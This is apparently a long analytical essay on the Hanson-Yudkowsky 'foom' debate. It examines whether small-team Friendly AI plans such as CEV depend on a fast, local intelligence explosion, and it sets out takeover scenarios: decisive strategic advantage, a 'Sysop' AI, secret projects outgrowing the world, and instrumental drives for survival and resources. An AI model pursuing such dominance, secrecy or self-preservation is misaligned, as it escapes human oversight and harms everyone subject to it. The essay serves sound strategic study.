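# How far small-team Friendly AI plans depend on a fast, local intelligence explosion

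## The plan to have a small team set the goals of the first superintelligence

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an artificial intelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay good while the AI rewrites itself. Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2000. Over the next few years he proposed that a small expert team should design the goals of the first AI able to improve itself. He thought such an AI would soon become more powerful than every person and institution on Earth, and its goals would then shape the future for everyone. The economist Robin Hanson doubted this. He expected progress in AI to spread across the whole economy, which would leave no single project with that much power. If Hanson is right, some parts of the plan fail and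 others may survive. Identifying which ones requires first separating the plan into its parts.

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued for years about "foom", their word for a sudden runaway by one project. In late 2008 they traded many posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, with more argument in the comments. In June 2011 they debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. MIRI collected the posts and a transcript of the debate in a 2013 e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. A guide on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had since moved to, also lists a 2014 post by Hanson. Their disagreement was narrower than the volume of writing suggests. At Jane Street, Hanson granted that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody ought to be working on the possibility, but he objected to how likely people took it to be.

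### Intelligence explosions and goal systems

The plan starts from an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better machine, which can then design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an intelligence explosion and its result "ultraintelligence", now usually called superintelligence, meaning a mind far beyond human ability. In a 2011 account of the idea, Yudkowsky allowed that an intelligence explosion could happen in other ways, such as people with brain implants designing the next generation of implants. He thought an AI rewriting its own source code would be the purest and fastest route. An AI that programmers build for this purpose is called a seed AI. It can start with modest ability if it can work on its own design, including the parts that do the improving.

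How such a machine uses its ability depends on its goal system, the part that determines which outcomes it acts to bring about. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design document, begins with a thermostat that steers a room toward 73 degrees by turning on the heat at 72 and the air conditioning at 74. A mind also steers, but it does so by prediction. It holds a model of the world as it is and a description of the world as desired, predicts where each available action would lead, and takes the one that leads closest to the desired state. Anything that helps achieve the final goal gets its value from that goal. Money, computing power and the machine's own survival are therefore useful to almost any goal system, and nothing in the mechanism makes the final goal humane.

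*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives an example of how this goes wrong. Well-meaning programmers train an AI on the problem of making humans smile, but they get the goal slightly wrong. The AI acquires a goal that tiny smiley faces fully satisfy, and once it is powerful enough, it tiles the solar system with them.

The term "Friendly AI" covers any design that avoids this sort of outcome. In 2001 Yudkowsky put two restrictions on such designs. A design may not rely on the AI staying limited in intelligence or believing something false, since either safeguard would fail as the AI improved. The designer should also assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force. Yudkowsky set both restrictions because he expected the AI to become far smarter than its makers.

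### The steps of the plan

Yudkowsky spread the plan over several documents, and he kept changing the details. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. The team finds a theory of goals that survive self-modification.
2. It builds a seed AI on that theory before anyone less careful builds one without it.
3. As the goal, it installs a procedure for working out what humanity would want, and leaves its own values out.
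4. The AI improves itself until it has no effective rival.
5. The AI acts on what the procedure returns, and everyone lives with the result.

Most of the technical work is in keeping the goals fixed. On 11 December 2008, in a post called "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky listed his positions without arguing for them. In his default case, researchers with shallow insights build an AI that makes haphazard changes to itself. Each change increases its ability but may also shift its values. Eventually the AI becomes smart enough to guarantee its own modifications, and from then on it permanently keeps whatever values it has at that point. In the case he hoped for, the team can guarantee from the start that the AI's goals will survive a billion successive rewrites.

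That guarantee would cover the rule by which the AI searches for actions, but not what those actions achieve in the world. One reason MIRI has given for treating the two differently is that an agent whose tactic fails can revise its picture of the world and try again, whereas an AI rewriting itself may have to make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophe. More hopefully, agents tend to preserve their goals. Gandhi, who does not want to kill people, would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. An AI with good goals should likewise reject a change that would spoil them, provided it can correctly predict the change's effects.

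In 2011 Yudkowsky described the small-team scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". A group much like the small AI projects of the day finds some new deep insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and after a while in its basement produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He guessed that this would take about ten more insights on the scale of Judea Pearl's work on causality, more than one and certainly fewer than a thousand, but said this was based on his feel for the literature and he couldn't quantify it. A related claim in the 2008 list is that a well-designed mind learns from so little data that a few programmers could teach it at first. The scenario depends heavily on the guess about insights, because a small group could find ten of them but could not build a mind that needed the accumulated knowledge of a civilisation, as Hanson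 believed it would.

The documents differ on how fast the AI has to improve. In 2001 Yudkowsky told designers to plan for a takeoff (the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it) lasting weeks or hours. This was partly a safety margin, like designing a bridge for heavier trucks than will ever cross it, but he also thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. The 2004 essay gives no speed and requires only that the careful team finish before somebody else "throws something together that only does recursive self-improvement." By 2008 he held that a takeoff of two years would still support his argument. Processors running at 2 GHz perform about 10<sup>15</sup> serial operations in a week, 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, and he considered even the range from a week to a century a narrow window. He therefore required less speed over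 time, but he still assumed that one project would pull away from all the others, which is a separate assumption from speed.

### Who gets there first

If the first self-improving AI takes control of everything, it matters enormously who builds it, a question Yudkowsky discussed at length in 2001. He described a line showing how clever a researcher has to be to create AI. The line starts far above human level and sinks slowly as computers get faster. A row of peaks below it represents the best projects of the day. AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak, so the cleverest team builds it first, as long as the line sinks slowly and intelligence matters more than funding.

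He also argued that making an AI Friendly would add little work. He expected even an all-out project to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on Friendliness, so a rival would gain almost nothing by skipping that work. He based this prediction on his own theory and had no actual project to measure.

He expected this to stop holding once computing power became abundant. Crude methods such as directed evolution (breeding programs and keeping the ones that perform) would then work as well as understanding does, and Friendliness is harder to achieve with them. A project that cheated would then win. He wrote that humanity might survive this with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred." He also warned that if funding came to matter more than cleverness, safety would depend on how widely the AI community had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. The Institute's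 strategy in 2001 was therefore to run its own Friendly AI project and to try to persuade other projects to adopt the theory. He had no faith in regulation, because he expected a committee to pick rules that sounded plausible but did not work.

By 2004 Yudkowsky's tone was more urgent. He worried less about terrorists than about brilliant, well-meaning university researchers with venture capital. He thought they were far more likely to build a superintelligence first, and that their mistakes would be just as fatal. He knew of at most one project, presumably his own, that met the challenge of moral caution, let alone the technical challenge.

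According to the 2001 document, the first self-modifying AI beyond human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world." Yudkowsky called the hoped-for version the Transition Guide, an AI that would develop the dangerous technologies safely and help humanity through the transition. He thought it would probably turn itself into a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in human space, under which harming someone without consent would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. He argued against a patchwork of separate AIs, each running its own territory, because with enough of them, one would eventually be an aggressor. He insisted that the AI, not the programmers, would choose between these arrangements, based on its goals and the facts.

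### Coherent extrapolated volition

The team would still have to choose which goals to install. The working assumption in 2001 was that the superintelligence should respect each individual's wishes, helping people get what they ask for and doing nothing to them without their consent. In 2004 Yudkowsky instead proposed a collective procedure called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

He explained "volition" with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his volition is B, because he would have asked for B if he had known. Extrapolating people's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further in one another's company. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says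 that Steve is a danger to others. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he would be horrified at the plan if he felt less hatred. On this account, Fred's volition does not include the murder.

The AI would extrapolate the wishes of all of humanity and act where they agree. It would use three rough measures. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, "muddle" is how far the wish contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity into a particular future. If the extrapolation is too chaotic to read, the AI should stop visibly and safely rather than guess.

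Some of this was already out of date when the essay appeared. Yudkowsky left in a passage explaining that he had come to see the weighting rules as features of a world people might later choose to live in. They did not have to be part of the starting procedure, and too much compromise at the start could lock in the programmers' first attempt. CEV was meant only as an "initial dynamic", whose most important purpose is to determine what humanity would want to replace it with, which might be a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. He gave up the individual version as a starting point for the same reason. A collective procedure can decide to hand everything over to individuals, but if each person's wishes governed only their own affairs, they could never change the rules for how those wishes interact, and any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

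Under Yudkowsky's plan, the programmers can stop the AI but not steer it. They might appoint a "Last Judge", someone broad-minded who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. If the answer is no, they can try another plausible definition of what humanity wants, up to about three in all, which he calculated would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future. They must not add a list of rights, even though he considered it a real possibility that a selfish 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He thought that protecting the minority in advance would be the programmers taking over the world.

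CEV assumes that the team can already build a safe AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, makes this condition explicit by describing CEV as what to do with an extremely advanced AI if you are extremely confident that you can align it on complicated targets.

### Hanson's objection that the attempt is an act of war

Yudkowsky wrote his 2008 list in reply to a post by Hanson, and he was plainly annoyed. He said that the first, middle and last thing he ever said about Friendly AI was that programmers must not impress their own values on the AI, and that it was neither fair nor accurate to describe the project as total war on the rest of humanity. He pictured a good superintelligence that would set up better background rules, fade from view and finally vanish when nobody needed it, but he added that he was not allowed to program even that.

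Hanson replied in the comments that making a more abstract choice is still choosing. A man can love Suzy, or kind and funny women, or whichever woman a panel of judges selects. The last is more abstract than the first, but it is still his love. Similarly, an AI that follows a procedure for weighing many people's wants is following a procedure that one team picked. Hanson said that this may well be a superior choice, and that the team may think the world should be grateful, but that many people will still see the attempt "as an act of war against them."

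Yudkowsky thought the word "love" was misleading because it implied that he wanted everyone's considered values to win out merely because he liked that outcome, the way someone likes cookies. He was trying to be fair. He argued that someone who could take a whole pie but volunteers to split it into three shares is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes it, even though splitting it reveals a preference for fairness. In his view, treating the two as equivalent would be like calling George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

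Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less than they seemed to about whether the team is making a choice. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that the programmers' choices would make huge differences whether they liked it or not. His pie example answers a charge about character fairly well, but it does little to answer Hanson's prediction about how other people would behave, since outsiders can't tell whether the team means to share power or seize it. Yudkowsky's own list includes the point that good intentions are common and easy to have.

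One of Yudkowsky's stated aims for CEV was to give people no motive to fight over the AI's starting point. He tested it by imagining al-Qaeda programmers careful enough to fear their own mistakes, and asking what advice they would want an atheist American Jew to follow if he were building the AI. They could hardly tell him to implement the Qur'an, since he would ignore it. They would tell him to distrust his present self and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, and then they would have reason to follow the same advice. The argument is ingenious, but it works only on rivals who already reason like Yudkowsky. Even for two projects of that kind, he said he didn't know whether they would have anything left to fight over.

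Hanson's last point was that if a foom took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of." Unlike the pie example, which relied on fairness, this reply relies on secrecy, and it requires a project that can outgrow the world for two years without being noticed.

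## Fast takeoff and local takeoff are separate assumptions

How long a takeoff lasts and how many projects share in it are different questions. A project that takes two years to outgrow the world is slow compared with the weeks or hours Yudkowsky planned for in 2001, but if it succeeds, it ends up as dominant as one that finishes in a week. People often use one word for both speed and locality. LessWrong's reference page *ai takeoff* defines a hard takeoff as an expansion over minutes, days or months, then describes it as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability, which leaves no name for a takeoff that is fast and happens everywhere.

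A takeoff is fast if it takes much less time than other people need to respond, and slow if they have time to act. A two-year takeoff might therefore be fast for a legislature but slow for a rival laboratory. A takeoff is local if one project outgrows the rest of the world combined, and shared if many projects and firms advance together with none far ahead.

In December 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about how much growth a local takeoff involves. Hanson measured an AI by its total capacity to do things, something like its economic product. He reasoned that an AI able to take over a world of roughly ten billion people must be about ten billion times as capable as one person, and he assumed that it would start out far less capable than a person. He guessed that its capacity would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. To do that within a week, the AI would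 have to double its capacity about every three hours.

Yudkowsky said that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right, unless Hanson meant the tail end, after the AI has nanotechnology (the ability to build things molecule by molecule). He pictured some number of years to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology, and more after it. But even if Hanson's sixty doublings take two years, each one takes about twelve days, while the world economy takes more than a decade to double. A local takeoff can take years, but it still requires one project to grow vastly faster than everyone else.

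Speed and locality combine in four ways:

| | One project outgrows the world | Many projects advance together |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | An AI in a basement passes everyone else within weeks | Simulated human brains spread through an economy that then doubles every month |
| **Slow** | A secret project pulls ahead over several years | Ordinary industrial growth |

### Fast growth across the whole economy

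Hanson's view was closest to the fast, shared case. He thought machines would most likely gain human abilities through emulation, which means scanning a particular human brain and running a computer model of it. At Jane Street, an audience member asked why a brain running twenty times faster wouldn't lead to a local foom. Hanson replied that as long as no team could run its emulations far more cost-effectively than the others, the economy would become more productive and grow faster without giving anyone a local advantage.

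Yudkowsky then raised an argument, which he attributed to the researcher Carl Shulman, that if one firm's emulations ran 10% faster, everyone would buy from that firm and it would soon control the whole market. Hanson doubted this because products can be better in many ways, and being even twice as good in one of them is not often a big advantage. Yudkowsky conceded the point for real life, "but only because the market is inefficient." He had just cited a study that found fivefold differences in productivity between factories, with the worst taking ten years to go out of business.

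In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that his laptop ran at about two billion cycles a second and his brain at about two hundred. A machine that thought a million times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Hanson answered that lots of people have fast computers in their basements, so the winner's machine would need something the others lacked. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept switching between denying that so large a gain was possible and saying that everyone would make it together. The complaint was reasonable, since the first claim is about speed and the second is about locality. In his closing remarks, Hanson agreed that growth could become very quick on a world scale, but said, "The issue is, how local will it be?" His write-up four days later left out the advantages of silicon and self-modifiable code, because every competing AI team would have them.

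Hanson acknowledged one way that emulation could produce a local jump. An emulation doesn't work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as a person and its owner can copy it. If computing power is already cheap when the first lab gets the scanning and modelling right, that lab can make a great many copies quickly. He thought this relatively unlikely, because he expected computing to still be expensive when the other technologies were ready. On his account, whether emulation leads to a local or a shared takeoff could depend on which of the technologies it needs arrives last.

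Near the end of the evening, another audience member tried to get Yudkowsky and Hanson to agree on how speed and locality are related. The questioner asked whether a local takeoff would be more likely if machines went from a tenth as good as people to ten times as good, at tasks such as designing AI, in a fairly short time. Yudkowsky thought it would. Hanson first asked whether one machine was improving itself or all the world's machines were getting better. He then said that the answer depends on how the timescales compare, since a year is a long time in a world economy that doubles every month.

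The questioner objected that the economy probably wouldn't be doubling every month at that point, at least not because of AI. Hanson gave another example, in which everyone shares improvements of 1% a day. Over a year that compounds to nearly fortyfold, and the development is still global. If one group doubles its ability alone, the gain is far smaller but more local. When the questioner pressed him, Hanson agreed that a faster jump is more likely to be local if all other speeds stay constant, and Yudkowsky accepted that wording. The concession is limited, because that condition doesn't hold in Hanson's emulation economy, where whatever speeds up the leader also speeds up its competitors.

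### A project that pulls ahead over years

Yudkowsky's two-year foom is a slow but local takeoff. Hanson replied that the world might have time to destroy the AI, in effect arguing that a slow takeoff may not stay local, and Yudkowsky then relied on secrecy. A one-week foom barely needs secrecy, since nobody could organise a response in time. Over two years, secrecy has to prevent that response, so Yudkowsky replaced the assumption of speed with an assumption of secrecy.

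*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about states racing to build superintelligence, supports Hanson here. If other states see early that a project will lead to a decisive military advantage, they can interfere with it. The paper adds that the leader would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation, which would be hard for a project that has to stay hidden. And if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state might not gain a decisive advantage.

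In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), an essay for the research project AI Impacts, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a lead could survive a more gradual takeoff. He used "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. "Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, from *Superintelligence* (2014), for technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder take over the world.

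In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project produces innovations at its own rate and can publish each one or keep it private. A project can use all public innovations plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private innovations has the most to work with. The other projects may together innovate faster and know more, but they can't use one another's secrets. In the model, the gap between the leader and the runner-up grows over time. Kokotajlo offered this as a way for one project to get between 0.3 and 3 years ahead, which at his assumed pace is equivalent to about thirty years of industrial progress.

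A few months later he decided that one of the essay's key arguments was "importantly flawed". In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he improved the argument and recommended leaving the original essay out of that year's collection of reviewed posts. So the essay shows that slow, local takeoffs are coherent, but is poor evidence that they are likely.

The toy model also differs from the local takeoff that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated. The leader in Kokotajlo's model has better technology than any single rival but never innovates faster than all of them combined. It would still have to turn its lead into control, and Kokotajlo was replying to people who expected coalitions to form against any frontrunner.

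### Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by clock time, starting from human-level AI. As AI Impacts summarises his scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Yudkowsky's two-year foom is therefore moderate. The scheme covers speed alone, and so does the argument Bostrom builds on it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives the basic formula:

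growth in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise during the takeoff and recalcitrance probably to fall, so he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The guide's writer did not think this argument held up. Even if it does, the formula describes one system and has no term for other people's systems.

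Bostrom also marked a "civilization baseline" on his graph, the combined intellectual ability of all humanity, and fixed it at the present level. In a shared takeoff, a hundred systems might pass that line in the same month without any of them dominating. In the next chapter, as Miles Brundage's *superintelligence review* describes, he considered whether one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A project with that advantage has it whether it took three days or thirty years to gain.

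In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by its effect on the economy. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. Because the definition uses total world output, it doesn't depend on who produces that output.

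Christiano did connect speed with locality elsewhere in the essay. He described the fast scenario, in a passage Yudkowsky later quoted, as one where growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, and whoever builds artificial general intelligence has a decisive strategic advantage. The strategic advantage is a prediction about fast takeoffs, and someone could accept the definition but reject the prediction.

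When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay online, Yudkowsky said that this was not his view either. He expected growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, with no period of 3,000% growth. If an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as output doubling within a year, he was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. He reasoned that regulation and reluctance would keep weaker AI from affecting the economy much, while an AI able to build its own nanotechnology could ignore those barriers.

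This disagreement shows a limit of the measure. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI improves gradually while remaining a small part of the economy. World output barely changes until AI is close to transforming everything, so output rises suddenly even though the technology improved gradually. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers a similar possibility, in which capabilities rise quickly inside laboratories but spread slowly outside them, so outsiders would see little until the laboratories decided to deploy their systems.

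The two definitions can give opposite answers for the four cases above. A secret project that works for two years and produces nothing until the end would be moderate by Bostrom's definition but fast by Christiano's, because no four-year doubling came first. An emulation economy could be slow by Christiano's definition if output doubled once over four years before it began doubling every month, however fast it grew afterward. Neither label depends on whether one project or thousands were responsible.

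### The 2011 motion

The Jane Street audience voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world than the first movers in farming and industry had. This is closer to a claim about locality than about speed, since only the word "soon" concerns speed. In Hanson's slightly stronger written version afterwards, first movers would quickly control a "much larger fraction" of their new world.

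Hanson used the farming and industrial revolutions as a historical baseline. In both, he said, the growth rate of the world economy rose a hundredfold or more within a very short time, yet neither left one small group in charge. He estimated that farming spread about half through the first farmers moving into new territory and half through locals who copied them and interbred with them. Edinburgh gained something from being at the start of the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. Northern Europe came closer, but its regions needed one another and a large economy around them, and other places could copy what they did.

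Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the rise of human intelligence, when one species beat all the others. Hanson agreed that humans had displaced their competitors, but thought this happened because other species could hardly share technology with humans or gain from working with them.

Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for and 33 against, so the motion failed by one vote and twenty fewer people took a side. The tally is very weak evidence about AI. The moderator called it "highly unscientific", and Hanson, who had won, remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

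The motion could also be true in a world where Yudkowsky's plan fails. If a few companies ended up producing most of the world's output, they would have done far better than Edinburgh, but each would still have to contend with the others.

### What the plan needs

The plan requires an AI with no effective rival. Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage describes this requirement more closely than any measure of takeoff speed does. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more strictly, as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by an opponent.

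A fast takeoff helps a small team that is slightly ahead because it turns a short lead into a large difference in ability. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought that a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. Those months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Under ordinary industrial growth, a lead of a few months would make little difference.

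But Aschenbrenner's months are decisive only if the leader can use them to do something the followers cannot undo. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that becoming superintelligent first does not guarantee this. There may be no fixed level of ability at which an AI becomes dominant, and several AIs may share the products of a breakthrough. The paper accepts that the leader might still become dominant before rivals who can see what it is doing have time to switch to its methods. A faster takeoff makes that more likely by giving rivals less time, but does not guarantee it, especially if the rivals are speeding up too.

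## The argument that a small team's choice of goals would count for little

If rivals keep pace, the team's AI is one capable system among many, and its goals govern only its own actions. Hanson's doubts about a local takeoff therefore lead to an objection to the plan itself, the swamping argument. According to this argument, one team's choice of goals has little effect in a shared takeoff because the outcome depends on many other systems.

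Hanson never set it out as a single argument. Reconstructed from several of his posts, it has five steps:

1. A tiny project settles the future only if its AI outgrows the rest of the world or can stop every other AI.
2. For that, its improvements have to compound at home, each one making the next easier to find, and they must not spread.
3. In a shared takeoff, improvements are numerous and small, and other projects copy them.
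4. The team's AI therefore remains one among many.
5. The goals of the other systems, or the competition between them, then decide the outcome.

This argument applies only if the takeoff is shared, so someone who expects a local one can accept it and still back the plan. For a team to pull far ahead, its improvements must both compound and stay secret. Compounding improvements that everyone copies at once speed up the whole field, while secret improvements that don't compound give the team only a fixed advantage, such as a product that works 30% better.

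### The basis in Hanson's posts

Early in the 2008 debate, Hanson (2008) asked in *Engelbart as UberTool?* what odds anyone should have given Doug Engelbart's team of taking over the world. Engelbart led the group that showed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to the public in 1968, and he planned to build tools that would help the team build better tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded in a follow-up post that most tools need thousands of small insights, as well as a few key ones, to be effective, and that the small insights usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

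The next day, in "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, taking firms that make lawnmowers or mobile phones as his first examples. The gap widens if competitors start with unequal resources, if earlier wins help with later ones, or if the design is "lumpy", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if firms need inputs from one another, because the winner's suppliers then gain too. Leaks also narrow it by letting others copy the best, and shared standards make leaked information easier to use. With more competitors, the best has a smaller lead over the second best but a larger lead over the average.

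Hanson used the list to explain why farming and industry produced much less lopsided results than the spread of our form of life, which seems to have wiped out all trace of any other on Earth. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, and thought it boded well for the future.

Yudkowsky disliked the post's title because he used "unFriendly" to describe an AI's values and behaviour, and a mind more powerful than all others could still be Friendly. After Hanson reworded a sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list. He added several more, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its further work. He thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative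 advantage than human teams building tools. So although they agreed on what would make a project dominant, they disagreed about how strongly some of those factors apply to AI.

Three weeks later, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson called locality "the real sticking point". He distinguished a system's architecture, its overall design, from its content, the many pieces of knowledge and skill it holds. He then imagined a large community of AI developers with real customers, mostly using common architectural standards and sharing content. Their AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and architecture matters little. Such an industry might grow very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the rest. This comes close to the whole swamping argument, but it is an illustration rather than evidence, because the conclusion follows from Hanson's assumptions that content matters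 most and that developers share it. He acknowledged that the dispute came down to how powerful architecture is and how quickly a project can find new insights into it.

The last step of the argument appears in "Two Visions of Heritage", where Hanson contrasted his picture of history with Yudkowsky's. In Hanson's picture, "a vast historical machine of impersonal competitive forces" determines the abilities, beliefs and values of small individuals. He described Yudkowsky's picture as one in which a team of geniuses builds a God that forever loves what they want it to love. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't represent his views "even poorly".

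Nine years after the debate, Hanson's *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) stated more exactly what a local explosion requires. A small team and its AI must together become more effective than the rest of the world combined, including all other AI teams, at one or more key tasks, such as innovation or theft. If a local explosion can happen, law, competition, social norms and politics may fail to restrain the winner, and safety depends more on the AI's initial design. Otherwise, Hanson saw little reason for outsiders to worry about that design, just as they rarely worry about how other people's firms are managed.

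If this argument is right, the danger that the plan was meant to prevent is also smaller. A careless team's AI would be one among many too, so its bad goals would count for as little as a careful team's good ones. This assumes that the AIs do not collectively leave humanity behind, which Yudkowsky thought they could do.

### Where Yudkowsky accepted the condition

Two years before the debate, Yudkowsky (2006) described a "first-mover effect" in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Under this effect, the outcome for intelligent life from Earth would depend mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some key threshold, such as being able to sustain its own improvement. A later post, *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose*, quotes the two assumptions he considered necessary for this effect. The first AI to cross the threshold must be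 able to wipe out humanity if it is unFriendly. If it is Friendly, it must be able to stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm, or protect humanity in some other way.

Yudkowsky reasoned the same way during the debate. In a post of 3 December 2008, he told Hanson that an AI's improvements to itself would probably stay local, because AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade them. He ended by calling for "careful crafting of the first superintelligence". Earlier in the post, he supposed for the sake of argument that AIs could trade improvements and that each AI got most of its improvements from outside. He concluded that humans would still be in trouble, because nobody could install those improvements in a biological brain. That may well be right, but his remedy looks odd in that case, because the first superintelligence would have no special power over the other AIs, and crafting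 it carefully would not protect anyone from them.

Yudkowsky's "Not Taking Over the World", posted twelve days later, openly assumes a hard takeoff and answers Hanson's charge that he wanted to take over the world. He wrote that if an AI improves itself extremely fast and its makers can specify its goals, it takes some work to find a way *not* to take over. He asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Doing nothing would also be a choice, because it would leave sick people sick and poor people poor, and someone with unlimited power can't claim they had no alternative. This reasoning is persuasive if the power exists, but a team whose AI has a millionth of the world's capacity faces no such choice, because the future will be much the same whether it acts or not.

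Hanson replied with a story about a dozen people around a ring of power on a pedestal. If he believed that whoever grabbed it first would become invincible, that the group could not make a deal, and that somebody was about to take it, he would ask himself whether he would use it better than that person. If so, he would grab it, though he accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and kill him before he got there. Yudkowsky said he was asking what Hanson would do with the ring, not whether he would take it. Hanson said he would think very carefully and get advice.

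Hanson was prepared to do much the same as Yudkowsky if the winner would take everything, and they differed mainly over how likely that was. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book of the debate, Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

At Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky went further and said that he would prefer more secrecy in general, because it favours "localized concentrations of intelligence", and that this made him feel slightly better about the outcome. Earlier, an audience member had suggested that a single key idea is easier to leak than a vast database of linked knowledge, and gave Gaussian processes, a statistical method, as an example. Yudkowsky replied "Shh!" He told Hanson that one group might have five insights of its own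 and get another ten from people in industry who published them without realising that it mattered who had them.

By then he was hoping for a local takeoff as well as predicting one. This makes sense given his plan, since a careful group can set the goals for everyone only if it has something the others lack. But secrecy also protects a careless group's lead, so his preference is reasonable only if the careful group gets ahead.

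In his closing remarks that evening, Yudkowsky said that Hanson's view depended on two beliefs. One was that intelligence comes from many little pieces developed in many places, so nobody gains a large advantage. The other was that a team with a small advantage still does only a tiny fraction of all the thinking that goes into AI, so its gains can't set off a chain reaction. These resemble the third and fourth steps of the swamping argument. Yudkowsky disagreed with both because he expected the first prototype that really worked to already have a large advantage.

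### How much faster the team would have to grow

A short calculation shows how demanding it is for one project to outgrow the world. Let *s* be the project's share of the world's total capacity to get things done. The odds *s*/(1 − *s*) then compare its capacity with everyone else's combined. If the project doubles its capacity every *a* years and the rest of the world doubles every *w* years, then after *t* years:

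odds = starting odds × 2<sup>*t*(1/*a* − 1/*w*)</sup>

Only the difference between the project's growth rate and the rest of the world's matters. If the project starts with a millionth of the world's capacity, the ratio of its capacity to the rest of the world's has to rise about a millionfold for it to reach half. That takes about 20 more doublings than the rest of the world makes in the same period.

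If the team's capacity doubles every month while the world's doubles every year, the team gains 11 relative doublings a year and reaches half of total capacity in about 22 months. If the team's capacity doubles every eight months, reaching half takes about 40 years. An eight-month doubling time means growing more than 180% a year, compared with 100% for the rest of the world, but after ten years the team would still have only about 32 millionths of the total. If the team and the world grow at the same rate, the team never reaches half, even if everyone's capacity doubles every week.

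Starting with a thousand times more capacity only halves the time a project needs to reach half of the world's capacity. A project that starts with a thousandth of the world's capacity, instead of the millionth in the first example, still needs 10 relative doublings. With monthly doubling, that takes about 11 months instead of 22.

In the formula, compounding makes the project grow faster, but copying makes the rest of the world grow faster too, which reduces the difference in growth rates. Showing that an AI can improve itself quickly therefore isn't enough to establish a local takeoff. The improvements also have to remain unavailable to others for about 20 relative doublings.

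### How much a head start is worth

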